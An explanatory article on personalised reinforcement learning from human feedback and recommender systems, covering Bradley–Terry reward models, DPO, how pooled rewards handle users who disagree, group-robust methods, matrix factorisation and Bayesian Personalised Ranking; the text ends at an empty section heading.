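# Personalised reinforcement learning from human feedback in recommender systems, and how it deals with users who disagree

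## Recommender systems, learning from human feedback, and differences between users

Personalised reinforcement learning from human feedback is a family of methods for training software on people's judgements when those people want different things. Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a model to human judgements of quality and then trains a system to score well on that model. It became widely known with the release of ChatGPT, and its usual form applies one standard of quality to everybody. Recommender systems, which choose the films, videos or products to show a user, have long drawn up a different list for each person. Researchers in the two fields now borrow from each other, and both groups have to decide what to do when users disagree.

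### What a recommender learns from

A recommender has far more items to offer than anyone could look through, so it estimates how much each user would like each candidate and shows them the candidates with the highest estimates. According to YouTube's account of its own system, in 2008 the site ranked videos by popularity and showed the top ones on a single "Trending" page, which not many people watched. Today it compares each person's viewing habits with those of similar viewers. Someone who likes tennis videos may get jazz videos because other people who like the same tennis videos also enjoy jazz. Predicting one user's preferences from other users' behaviour is called collaborative filtering.

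Nobody can directly observe whether someone likes a video. Clicks are plentiful, but a click only shows that a title or thumbnail looked promising, and YouTube realised in 2011 that people were clicking through video after video to find the one they wanted. It added watch time as a signal for recommendations in 2012, and views immediately dropped by 20%. Watch time also misleads, because people stay up late watching things they later regret. So YouTube also asks viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counts watch time as "valued" only if the video got four or five. Most viewings never get a rating, so YouTube trains a model on the ratings it has to predict the ones other viewers would have given, and holds back some real ratings to check the predictions.

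Facebook does something similar for Reels, its short-video feed. In a random sample of viewing sessions, it asks users to rate from 1 to 5 how well a video matches their interests. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that the company's older rules for inferring interest from behaviour had a precision of 48.3% when measured against those answers, so slightly more than half of the videos they flagged as matches were not. A small model trained on the survey answers reached 63.2%, though more than a third of the videos it flagged were still not matches.

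Comparisons are another kind of feedback. A person sees two options and picks the better one. RLHF for language models runs mostly on these.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

People usually find it easier to choose between two answers than to write a good one. The standard procedure for learning from human feedback takes advantage of this. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure in three phases.

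1. Developers fine-tune a language model on high-quality examples of the task.
2. The model produces two answers, A and B, to the same prompt x, and a human labeller picks one. From many such choices the developers fit a reward model, r(x, y), which gives a number to any answer y.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy, meaning the trained model that writes the answers, so that its answers earn high reward.

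The second phase needs some assumption about how rewards produce choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If the two answers have equal rewards, the labeller picks answer A half the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, the labeller picks it 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, 88% of the time. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the rewards, so adding 10 to both leaves them unchanged. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, this means we can't learn from the data how good an answer is in absolute terms. They also note that if the reward is a weighted sum of features, fitting it is logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features.

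Training minimises this loss:

loss = − average of log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

A comparison adds about 0.13 to the total before averaging if the reward model gets it right by a gap of 2, and about 2.13 if it gets it wrong by the same gap, so confident mistakes influence the fit most.

In the third phase the policy π maximises average reward minus a penalty, β × KL(π ‖ π₀). Here π₀ is the model from the first phase, KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy has moved from it, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalised. Without the penalty, the policy would drift towards answers unlike any the labellers judged, for which the reward model's scores are unreliable.

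Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It keeps the Bradley–Terry loss but replaces an answer's reward with β times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the policy to its probability under π₀.

RLHF is now one of several methods developers use to train a language model after its initial training. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places it in the stage that deals with style and with preferences that are hard to quantify, alongside other stages for following instructions and for tasks with checkable answers. People are more likely to disagree about style and these preferences than about what the other stages teach.

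These methods can also be applied outside text. Liu and colleagues describe most RLHF as a contextual bandit, a problem in which a system is given a situation, takes one action and receives one reward. A recommender that shows a film and receives a rating fits the same description, with the film in place of the text answer.

### What it means for users to disagree

Each row of training data in the procedure above holds a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, but doesn't record who made the choice. This omission is harmless if everyone has the same preferences and their choices differ only by accident. Preference heterogeneity means that people's preferences differ systematically. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) formalises this by giving each type of person i its own reward function rᵢ, with the Bradley–Terry formula holding separately for each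 type.

The Bradley–Terry model treats choices as noisy, so even a person with perfectly stable tastes will sometimes pick the option they like less. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) represents the amount of noise explicitly with a scale that divides the reward gap. A larger scale brings the choice closer to a coin toss.

Disagreement between users and indifference can look identical in pooled data. Suppose half of a service's users prefer action films to documentaries by a reward gap of 2, and the other half prefer documentaries by the same gap. The first half pick the action film 88% of the time and the second half 12%, so the pooled figure is 50%, the same as for a population with no preference. A single shared reward fits a gap of zero in both cases, which is correct for the indifferent population but wrong for every user in the divided one. Asking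 the same person twice distinguishes the cases, as long as the data records who gave each answer. Two answers from one person agree about 79% of the time in the divided population and half the time in the indifferent one.

Fitting one score to everybody's comparisons involves a decision about how to combine different people's wishes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this a social-choice assumption. DPO makes the same assumption, because it changes how the reward enters the loss but not whose comparisons are used.

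Context can also cause apparent disagreement. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, observe that even a single user prefers different styles of response in different settings. A parent who picks cartoons on Saturday morning and thrillers at night has not contradicted herself, and the remedy is to include the time of day in x rather than model her as two users. Tastes also change over the years. Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized Alignment*, list this "preference drift" among the main technical problems of recommendation. Drift differs from noise because the old answers were accurate when the user gave them but are now out of date.

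People can also agree on which answer is better but differ in how strongly they prefer it. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) models this by letting β, which DPO normally fixes at one value, vary between comparisons according to a learned distribution. Because β is always positive, varying it can represent mild and strong preferences for the same answer, but not opposite preferences between two people.

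### Where economists met the problem first

MixDPO takes its central idea from econometrics, which has long dealt with differences in taste. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) recounts that discrete choice models first described how people tell perceptual stimuli apart and how they choose between means of urban transport. The standard model, the logit, is the same as the Bradley–Terry formula when there are two options. In its plain form, it gives all travellers the same tastes.

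The mixed logit drops that assumption. McFadden and Train (2000), in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, trace it to two papers of 1980 and write it, in essence, as

P(i) = ∫ L(i; a) dG(a)

Here a is a set of taste weights (such as how much a person minds cost or time), L(i; a) is the ordinary logit probability that someone with those weights picks option i, and G is the distribution of weights across the population. The formula averages many logits, one for each kind of person. If G contains only a few distinct sets of weights, the population falls into a few classes. McFadden and Train proved that, under mild conditions, a mixed logit can approximate as closely as one likes any model in which people maximise a partly random utility. The theorem does not specify which distribution to use or how complicated it has to be.

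G is enough to forecast how many people will take the bus, but marketers wanted to know about particular customers. Rossi and Allenby, in *Bayesian Statistics and Marketing* (2003), split the task into a model of how one household behaves and a model of how households differ. In most product categories, they noted, a household's purchase records rarely contain more than 20 observations. A hierarchical model addresses this by estimating each household's tastes from both its own purchases and the distribution of tastes across all households. A household with three purchases gets an estimate close to the average, while the estimate for a household with two hundred is based mostly on its own purchases. Allenby, Rossi and McCulloch (2005), in *Hierarchical Bayes Models*, describe the typical data as many units with just a few observations each. The feedback that most users give to a recommender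 or a chatbot is similarly sparse.

### Two places for the user

A system can take account of who the user is in two ways. Xie and colleagues write the personalised reward as r(x, y, u), where x is the prompt, y is the answer and u is the user. Taken literally, this is one function with the same weights for everybody, which takes the user as an input, such as an identifier, a viewing history or a written description. Alternatively, each user can have a separate reward rᵤ(x, y), or a separate set of weights inside a larger model.

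The input route can give users different recommendations while applying the same rule to everyone. For example, a rule might score every film by the share of the user's last ten films that belong to the same genre. A user who has watched eight thrillers and two comedies then sees thrillers first, and a user with the opposite history sees comedies first. YouTube's homepage works on this principle at a much larger scale, relying mainly on watch history. According to YouTube's help page, if a user has turned the history off and has little earlier history to draw on, the homepage shows a search bar and a menu but no recommended videos.

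A single function can serve people differently if it takes the user as an input, which is why recommenders were personalised long before personalised RLHF became a concern. The usual RLHF reward, r(x, y), depends only on the prompt x and the response y, so two people who type the same question get the same score for the same answer. In Guan and colleagues' comparison of the fields, the main difference is that recommenders use the user's past interactions, whereas general alignment of language models has no equivalent input.

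Separate weights for each user take more storage and need enough feedback from that user to train, but they can capture tastes that a shared function cannot infer from the user's history. The two approaches are not always distinct. Matrix factorisation combines them by learning a short list of numbers for each user and feeding it into a formula common to all users.

### Training without collecting the feedback

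Everything so far assumes that the feedback reaches one server. In federated learning, the participants, or clients, keep their data and send only updated models. A client is often a phone, but it can be a group of people or an organisation. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the standard method, FedAvg.

Consider a model with a single weight, which says how strongly to favour documentaries over action films, and two clients. Ana's phone holds 30 ratings and Ben's holds 10. The server sends both phones the current weight, 0.5. Each phone trains on its own ratings, usually for several passes. Ana likes documentaries and her phone arrives at 0.9; Ben does not, and his arrives at 0.1. Both send back the new weight and keep the ratings. The server averages the weights in proportion to the number of ratings:

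(30/40) × 0.9 + (10/40) × 0.1 = 0.70

The next round starts from 0.70 on both phones. Ben's ratings pulled the value towards 0.1, but Ana rates more films, so he now has a model further from his taste than the one he started with. With many clients, the server picks a random fraction of them each round.

McMahan and colleagues found that averaging the weights of two neural networks produced a bad model when the networks had started from different random weights, but worked surprisingly well when they had started from the same ones. This is why every round of training begins with a common model. Both networks learned from random samples of the same set of handwritten digits, so the test did not cover users who disagree.

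FedAvg keeps each user's data on their device, but it may not give Ben a model that suits him. Developers can handle users like Ana and Ben in four broad ways. They can fit one shared reward to everybody's feedback, which gives all users the same compromise. They can sort people into groups and fit a reward for each group. They can pool all the feedback on one server and learn a reward for each user, so that feedback from people who have answered a lot helps to model people who have answered little. Or they can learn a reward for each user while the feedback stays on that user's device, as in FedRLHF, a framework that combines federated learning with RLHF.

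## One reward for everyone, or one for each group

Most RLHF trains a single reward model for all users, partly because this is simpler and partly because feedback is scarce. If 10,000 users each answer 20 comparisons, a shared model learns from 200,000 answers, while a model for one user learns from 20. *Principled RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the choice as a trade-off between bias and variance. A model trained on one person's 20 answers has high variance, meaning that another 20 answers from the same person could have produced a very different model. A model trained on everyone's answers is stable but biased, because it describes a typical user who may not resemble any real user.

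Pooling can also average out individual quirks. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat each user's liking for an item as the average liking across all users plus a personal deviation. They proved that if the deviations are independent and follow the same distribution for every item, a pooled reward ranks the items by their averages, given enough data and one further mild condition. So a pooled reward copes well with differences in taste as long as no item divides people more than another. This would not hold for a pleasant comedy and a film that people either love or hate.

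Some standards should arguably be the same for everyone. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) argues that one policy may be better than many where a broadly accepted notion of truth or safety matters more than individual taste, and that personalisation can itself make a system less safe. A shared reward also requires no profile of the individual, so developers can train it on answers with the names removed and use it for visitors the service knows nothing about.

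### A divided audience

Suppose 60% of a service's users prefer film A to film B with probability 0.9, and the other 40% prefer A with probability only 0.1. Pooling their answers gives

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a probability of 0.58 corresponds to a reward gap of log(0.58 / 0.42), or about 0.32. The real gaps are 2.2 for the majority and −2.2 for the minority, so the fitted value is wrong for both groups. A recommender that maximises this reward shows A to everyone, including the 40% of users who would reject it nine times in ten. More data would only make the estimate of 0.58 more precise. If the recommender knew each user's group, the film it showed would match the user's choice 90% of the time, instead of 58%.

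The KL penalty softens this a little by stopping a policy from always choosing the highest-scoring option. A policy that starts by showing each film half the time ends up showing A 58% of the time if β is 1, and 96% of the time if β is 0.1. But both groups still get the same mixture of films.

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025) proved in *MiCRo* that when a population is a mixture of different groups, a single Bradley–Terry model has an error that no reward function, however flexible, can remove. In the film example, the best shared reward has an average training loss of 0.68, barely better than the 0.69 of a coin toss. A model that takes each answer's group as an input has a loss of 0.33.

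### A pooled reward counts votes

With only two films, the pooled reward reflects the share of answers favouring each. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that with more items, it ranks them by Borda count, a quantity from voting theory that gives the probability that a randomly chosen user prefers an item to a randomly chosen alternative. Shirali and colleagues showed that DPO produces the same ranking. If all users share one reward function, ranking by Borda count gives the same order as ranking by that reward, so the distinction matters only when users disagree.

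A Borda count gives little weight to how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom come from high-income families. Most applicants' feedback favours answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This helps the majority slightly and badly hurts the students who need the money.

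Shirali and colleagues give a numerical example of a similar case. Nine users in ten slightly prefer response 2 to response 1 (a reward of 1 against 0.5), while the tenth finds response 2 offensive (−10 against 0.5). Response 1 has the higher average reward, 0.5 against −0.1. But response 2 has the higher Borda count, 0.53 against 0.47, so the pooled reward ranks the offensive response higher. This isn't always a defect because, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out, catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

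The count also depends on how often each alternative appears in the data. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, half the users assign three responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other half assign them 3, 9 and 4. Response 2 has the highest average. If response 3 makes up 2% of the alternatives in the training data, the pooled reward also puts response 2 ahead of response 1. If its share rises to 4%, response 1 overtakes response 2, even though the users' rewards haven't changed. A recommender could therefore change which of two films it recommends because a third film was included in more comparisons.

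A bland compromise can also rank first. Suppose a third of users love long summaries, a third love short ones, and a third mildly prefer medium ones. In Shirali and colleagues' version of this case, medium summaries have the lowest average reward but the highest Borda count. The margin is tiny (0.502 against 0.499), but a system that maximises the learned reward picks the top-ranked option however small its lead.

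To find out how often such reversals could occur with real opinions, they estimated how much different groups of respondents valued each option in 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. Changing the mix of alternatives changed the Borda ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top choice for 136.

### Why a better algorithm is not enough

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average reward from the same anonymous answers, even with unlimited data. Shirali and colleagues extended the result to a wide class of choice models.

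This is because different populations can produce identical data, as the divided and indifferent audiences did earlier. In the example of the offensive response, 56% of the pooled answers favour response 2, as would happen if everybody preferred it by a reward gap of 0.24. Response 2 has the higher average reward in that uniform population, but response 1 does in the divided one, so any algorithm choosing from these answers alone must be wrong about one of the two populations.

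Shirali and colleagues use pairs of answers from the same person, who can stay anonymous, to estimate how much the reward gap varies between people. They then use this estimate to make an approximate correction to DPO's formula. An exact method exists if every type of user judges every pair, but it learns only from the pairs on which all the types agree. They prove that with more than three types, any exact method that trains the policy directly must discard the disagreements.

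One practical suggestion is to fit a reward for each type of user, average those rewards, and relabel the training data with the average. So a developer who wants one policy for everybody may still have to model the differences between users first.

In the film example, even a correct average reward doesn't help the 40% of users who disagree with the majority. The average gap is 0.6 × 2.2 − 0.4 × 2.2 = 0.44 in favour of A, so the system still shows A to everyone.

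Developers can at least find out where a shared reward hides disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues' own method predicts a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. They tested it on a dataset in which some comparisons were about helpfulness and others about harmlessness, but the model's inputs didn't include which was which. When they trained on each kind separately, the responses accounted for 89% and 77% of the variation in scores. On the combined data they accounted for only 53%, a correct sign that the model's inputs were missing something.

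They also tested the reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. Scoring each answer by the pessimistic end of its range cut this to 13%, and accuracy in judging helpfulness fell by only two percentage points. Caution about divisive answers makes sense for safety, but it is less useful for films, since a divisive film may be what some users want.

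### Protecting the smaller group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, set out to measure what a shared reward costs each group. They compare a policy trained on the pooled reward with one trained for a single group, and judge both by that group's own reward. Their "impossibility" theorem puts a floor under the difference, assuming that rewards are weighted sums of features. The floor is proportional to

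ε × (1 − η)

where η is the group's share of the feedback and ε measures how far its preferences stand apart from other people's. In the film example ε is 0.8, which makes the product 0.48 for the minority and 0.32 for the majority.

In another test, GPT-4 played annotators from two groups with different preferences. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted one group's choices with 67% accuracy and the other's with 70%. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is worse than guessing. A developer could easily miss this, because overall accuracy, weighted by the number of users in each group, is about 69% in both cases.

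MaxMin-RLHF, the method they propose, has two stages. It first sorts the annotators into groups by alternating between two steps: assign each person to the reward model that best predicts their choices, then refit each reward model to the people assigned to it. It then trains one policy to do as well as possible for whichever group it currently serves worst:

maximise over π: (the lowest of the groups' average rewards under π) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

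On one pair of simulated groups, the resulting policy beat the original language model 58% of the time by the majority's standards and 56% by the minority's. A policy trained on a shared reward, with ten times as much data from the majority, beat it 56% and 45% of the time. GPT-4 judged the responses to only 50 test prompts, so the small differences mean little, but the 11-point gap for the minority fits the theory.

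How much this approach can achieve depends on whether one output can please both groups. In another of Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments, 80% of the simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. The policy learned to write reviews that were both positive and short. In the example with two films, neither film pleases both groups. If each group gives its favourite a reward of 2.2 and the other film 0, the best policy for the worst-off group, leaving the KL penalty aside, shows each film half the time. The minority gets its favourite more often than before, but the share of all users who get theirs falls from 60% to 50%.

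A more basic objection to max-min is that a developer has to decide what counts as zero for each group's rewards to identify the worst-off group, and comparisons can't determine that. Adding 10 to all of the minority's rewards would not change its predicted choices, but the majority would then always count as worst off, and the policy would go back to showing A to everyone. Shirali and colleagues proved that, under weak assumptions, only a weighted sum of the groups' rewards (plus a constant) avoids this problem.

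Park and colleagues study a family of rules for combining rewards, with the plain average in the middle and the minimum at one extreme. They also examine how users can gain by exaggerating under many of these rules. Consider a rule that takes the lowest probability anyone gives to each answer, then rescales these so that they add up to 1. Suppose there are two answers, and one labeller thinks answer 1 should have a probability of 0.6 while everyone else thinks 0.2. The lowest probabilities are 0.2 for answer 1 and 0.4 for answer 2, so answer 1 ends up with one third. If the lone labeller instead claims to want 0.87, the lowest probabilities become 0.2 and 0.13, and answer 1 ends up with about 0.6, which is what that labeller really wanted. Borda counts can also reward dishonesty, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note.

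Park and colleagues propose charging each labeller for the amount by which their report makes the result worse for everybody else, which makes honesty the best strategy whatever the others do. They suggest that a government could levy the charge as a tax, or that a company could build it into labellers' pay. It's hard to see how a film service could charge customers for rating films. Exaggeration is less of a worry if each user's feedback affects only their own recommendations, since a user who exaggerates then mostly spoils their own list.

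### Training for each group

If the groups are known, a model can take the group as an input. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, add a description of the group to each prompt, so that the policy can answer the same question differently for different groups. (Group Relative Policy Optimization, an unrelated method, has the same initials.) The objective is

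minimise over π: the highest DPO loss of any group

Training starts with a weight for each group. At each step, the algorithm draws a comparison from one group and raises that group's weight according to how badly the model predicted the choice, with an adjustment for small groups. It then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1 and updates the model in proportion to that group's weight. Groups whose choices the model predicts poorly therefore gain increasing influence. The loss depends only on differences in reward, so the choice of zero doesn't affect it, unlike in MaxMin-RLHF.

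In the film example, a policy that is given the user's group can show A to one group and B to the other, so neither group's preference has to override the other's. The weights then determine only which group's preferences get the most emphasis in training.

Ramesh and colleagues tested a variant of the method on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. It lowered the worst-off group's loss and narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served groups, compared with the same training without the weights. The weights rose for two groups, those whose answers the language model had predicted worst before this training. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the method offers little advantage when groups are equal in size and equally easy to learn, and that focusing on the worst-off group can lower average performance.

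### Finding groups in the answers

Often nobody has recorded which group a user belongs to, and the obvious labels may not match differences in taste. Park and colleagues propose to learn the groups and their rewards together. With K groups, the objective is

maximise over r₁, …, r_K: Σᵢ maxₖ Σⱼ log P(answer j of user i, given reward rₖ)

Each user's answers count towards whichever reward fits them best. The idea comes from federated learning, where it is used to cluster clients. Park and colleagues also describe a DPO version that repeatedly picks a few users, assigns each to the policy that best fits their choices, and trains each policy a little further on its new users. Their results on this are theoretical.

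Assigning a user to a group can take very little feedback if the groups' preferences differ widely. In the film example, a new user who picks B once belongs to the minority with probability 0.36 / 0.42, or 86%, but real groups are unlikely to be so distinct.

Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, clustered real annotators who had compared summaries of Reddit posts in the TL;DR dataset. They trained a reward model that learned a list of 16 numbers for each of 21 annotators, and split the annotators into two groups by how similar their lists were. They then trained a reward model for each group. Their "win rate" is the share of held-out comparisons in which a reward model picks the summary the annotator preferred.

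| Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| All 21 annotators together | 52.1% |
| Group 1 | 53.2% |
| Group 2 | 52.7% |

These differences are very small, and all three models do only slightly better than guessing. There are also no separate results for the pooled model on each group, so group 1 may simply have been easier to predict.

It also isn't clear that the groups are real. In an earlier run with lists of eight numbers, the most similar pair of annotators that Shashidhar and colleagues mention had a similarity of 0.80, where 1 means that the two lists point in the same direction. The 21 annotators form 210 pairs, and random lists would produce about one pair with a similarity of at least 0.80 on average. In the 16-number lists, the highest similarity they mention is 0.45, but chance alone would usually produce a pair at around 0.6. Shashidhar and colleagues call the work preliminary.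 It shows how to run such an experiment, but it is weak evidence that grouping annotators helps.

MiCRo, the method of Shen and colleagues, relaxes the requirement that each user belong to one group. It learns several reward components and mixes their predictions:

P(chosen preferred to rejected) = Σₖ wₖ(x) × σ(rₖ(x, chosen) − rₖ(x, rejected))

The weights wₖ depend on the prompt x, so a coding question and a request for a poem can draw on different components. The first stage of training uses ordinary comparisons and needs no group labels. An extra term in the loss penalises letting any one component dominate.

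In the second stage, a small network called a router learns to set the weights from additional context, such as a user's instructions or interaction history. Suppose two components start with equal weights, and one gives the user's actual choice a probability of 0.9 while the other gives it 0.1. At the standard setting, the target weights for that context become 0.9 and 0.1, and the router learns to predict them. The components stay fixed, so this stage needs only a few labelled examples. Shen and colleagues report that the full system matches methods with complete supervision.

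For two of their three training sets, Shen and colleagues took responses that annotators had rated on several criteria and turned the ratings on each criterion into comparisons. The disagreement in these sets is therefore largely between criteria, such as helpfulness and conciseness, rather than between people. Different people may well weigh the same criteria differently, but the experiments on these sets don't test whether the components would match real groups of users.

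### Users who do not fit

Xie and colleagues use groups because pooling users' sparse feedback provides more data for learning each reward, but a group reward can be accurate only for people who resemble the group.

Park and colleagues' bound on the error of clustering has terms that shrink as each user gives more answers. It also has a term for the average distance between users' preferences and those of their cluster, which more answers do not reduce.

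Suppose the majority who like film A also prefer musicals to westerns, while the minority who like film B prefer westerns. A user who likes film A and westerns will get a wrong recommendation from either group's reward. Mixing the two rewards does not help, because any weight that favours film A also favours musicals.

People in the same group can also disagree. In the experiment on five countries, Ramesh and colleagues treated each country's most popular survey answer as the one its people preferred. Someone in Egypt with a minority view still gets the country's most popular answer, just as 40% of the film service's users got film A.

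Adding groups reduces the mismatch but leaves less feedback for each group. Ten independent tastes with two options each make 1,024 kinds of user. If the 10,000 users from the start of this section were split evenly among them, each group would have about ten people and 200 answers.

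## Per-user models in recommender systems

Ten independent yes-or-no tastes divide users into 1,024 groups, but ten numbers are enough to describe one user's tastes. Matrix factorisation, a classic method in recommender systems, represents each user by a short list of such numbers and each item by a matching list. It learns both lists from all users' feedback, so a user can have a personal model without supplying all the data for it.

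### Matrix factorisation

The Netflix Prize was a public competition to predict film ratings. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009) write in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* that it showed matrix factorisation gives better recommendations than the older nearest-neighbour methods, which look up similar users or items.

Suppose Ana likes documentaries, Ben prefers action films, and each list has two numbers, the first for action and the second for factual content. Ana's list is (0.5, 2) and Ben's is (2, 0.5). The system predicts a rating out of 5 by multiplying the user's first number by the film's first number, multiplying their second numbers, and adding the two products. This sum is the dot product of the two lists.

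| Film | Film's numbers | Prediction for Ana | Prediction for Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thriller | (2, 0) | 1 | 4 |
| Ocean documentary | (0, 2) | 4 | 1 |
| Motor-racing documentary | (1.5, 1) | 2.75 | 3.5 |

For example, Ana's predicted rating for the racing documentary is 0.5 × 1.5 + 2 × 1 = 2.75. If wᵤ is the list for user u and hᵢ is the list for item i, the prediction is

x(u, i) = wᵤ · hᵢ

Nobody types in these numbers. Training starts from random values and adjusts them to reduce

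loss = Σ (rating − wᵤ · hᵢ)² + λ × (sum of the squares of all the numbers in the lists)

The first sum covers only the ratings users have given. The second term keeps the numbers small. Without it, a system with long lists can fit the known ratings almost perfectly and still predict the missing ones badly.

Suppose Ben now watches the racing documentary and rates it 3, when the system had predicted 3.5. A small training step (of size 0.1, ignoring the λ term) changes the film's numbers from (1.5, 1) to (1.4, 0.975) and Ben's from (2, 0.5) to (1.925, 0.45). His predicted rating falls to 3.13. By changing the film's numbers, Ben's feedback also helps to predict Ana's ratings. Her predicted rating falls from 2.75 to 2.65, although she hasn't rated the film.

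In the FedAvg example, Ana's ratings pulled Ben's model away from his taste because the two shared every weight. With per-user models, they share only the films' numbers, and Ana's own list stays at (0.5, 2) whatever Ben does. The model can now also represent the user who likes both film A and westerns, since one list can hold a high number for each.

In real systems the numbers have no labels. Koren and colleagues say that some turn out to measure recognisable qualities, such as depth of character development or quirkiness, while others are impossible to interpret. A new user has no list yet, so the system usually keeps the items' numbers fixed and fits only the new user's list to their first few actions.

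### Comparisons nobody was asked to make

Most people rarely rate anything, but shops record what each customer buys. *BPR* (Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues, 2012; first presented in 2009) aims to learn personal rankings from such records. These records contain no clear dislikes, because a customer who never bought a book may not want it or may never have come across it.

Developers commonly scored every purchase as 1 and everything else as 0. Rendle and colleagues point out that a model flexible enough to fit this data perfectly would be useless, because it would give 0 to every item the customer hadn't bought, and those are the items it has to rank.

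Their method, Bayesian Personalised Ranking (BPR), turns the records into comparisons. If Ana watched film i and didn't watch film j, BPR assumes that she prefers i to j. It assumes nothing about two films she has watched, or two she hasn't. The probability of a preference is

P(user u prefers i to j) = σ(x(u, i) − x(u, j))

and training minimises

loss = − Σ log σ(x(u, chosen) − x(u, not chosen)) + λ × (sum of squares)

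Apart from the λ term and the lack of averaging, this is the Bradley–Terry loss that developers use to fit reward models in RLHF. But x(u, i) is a separate reward for each user, and every comparison identifies the user it came from.

With the scores in the table, BPR gives a 95% chance that Ana prefers the ocean documentary to the thriller. If she watches the ocean documentary and not the thriller, that comparison adds 0.05 to the loss. If she watches the racing documentary and not the ocean one, a preference to which BPR gave a 22% chance, the comparison adds 1.5. The training step for the second comparison gets about 16 times the weight of the first.

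Like other rewards fitted to comparisons, BPR's scores have no fixed zero, so they can't show whether Ana enjoys films more than Ben does. A recommender that ranks films separately for each user doesn't need this comparison.

Rendle and colleagues tested BPR on 426,612 purchases by 10,000 customers of an online shop, and on 565,738 ratings by 10,000 Netflix users. They removed the star values from the Netflix data, so the task was to predict which films a person would rate. For each user they hid one action, then measured how often the model ranked the hidden item above an item the user had never chosen, a test on which random guessing would score 0.5.

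Matrix factorisation represents each user and each item as a list of numbers. It performed better when trained with Bayesian Personalised Ranking (BPR) than with other methods. On the Netflix data, the BPR version did about as well with 8 numbers per list as a competing method did with 128. A version trained on squared error without regularisation got worse as the lists grew longer.

They also calculated the highest score that any single ranking shown to everybody could reach, by fitting that ranking to the hidden test items. On the Netflix data this ceiling was 0.88, so a good list of popular films can score well. But even a simple personalised method easily beat the ceiling, so better training of a shared ranking could not close the gap.

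Recommender researchers were using comparisons to fit a separate reward for each user 13 years before the release of ChatGPT. Language-model researchers later used the same structure and called it reward factorisation. Recommenders did not need the last phase of RLHF, in which a policy learns to earn high reward, because a shop with 4,000 products can score all of them for each customer and sort the list. A language model has too many possible answers to a question to score them all.

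### Looking past the next click

Sorting by predicted score has two weaknesses. The system collects reactions only to the items it shows, and it does not account for how one recommendation affects the next.

A contextual bandit deals with the first weakness by showing some items whose appeal is uncertain, to test whether people like them. This leads to a few poor recommendations.

Full reinforcement learning also deals with the second. Xue, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *PrefRec*, give a typical formulation. The state describes the user, with fixed facts such as age and changing ones such as how often they "like" videos. The action is a recommendation. The user's reaction produces a reward and a new state, and the policy tries to maximise

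r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a sensational video earns a reward of 1 today, after which the user leaves for good. The first part of a series earns only 0.5, but brings the user back for four more parts worth 0.5 each. With γ at 0.9, the series is worth 2.05 in total. A bandit would choose the sensational video.

In this formulation the user enters as an input, through the state, and all users share the policy's weights.

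Recommenders also tend to show several items at once, and there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 videos from 100. In 2019 Ie and colleagues at Google proposed SlateQ, which makes the choice manageable by assuming that the user picks at most one video from the list and that what happens next depends only on that video. The long-term value of a list is then the average value of its videos, weighted by the chance that the user picks each one. If a user has a 50% chance of picking a video worth 4 and a 30% chance of picking one worth 10, and picking nothing is worth 0, the list is worth 5. The system has to learn only one value for each video, given the user's state, instead of one for each list.

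In 2019, Chen and colleagues trained a YouTube recommender with a policy-gradient method, which raises the probability of an action according to the reward that followed it. Their training data came largely from other recommenders, so they reweighted it. If the old system showed a video in 1% of cases and the new policy would show it in 3%, the video's reward is multiplied by three.

A second correction accounts for the site showing K videos at a time. It multiplies the update by K(1 − π)ᴷ⁻¹, where π is the video's current probability of being picked in a single draw. With 10 places to fill, the multiplier is 9.9 for a video with a probability of 0.1%, but only 0.02 for one with a probability of 50%, which will almost certainly make the list already. Both SlateQ and this system went through live experiments on YouTube.

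### Behaviour is a poor record of preference

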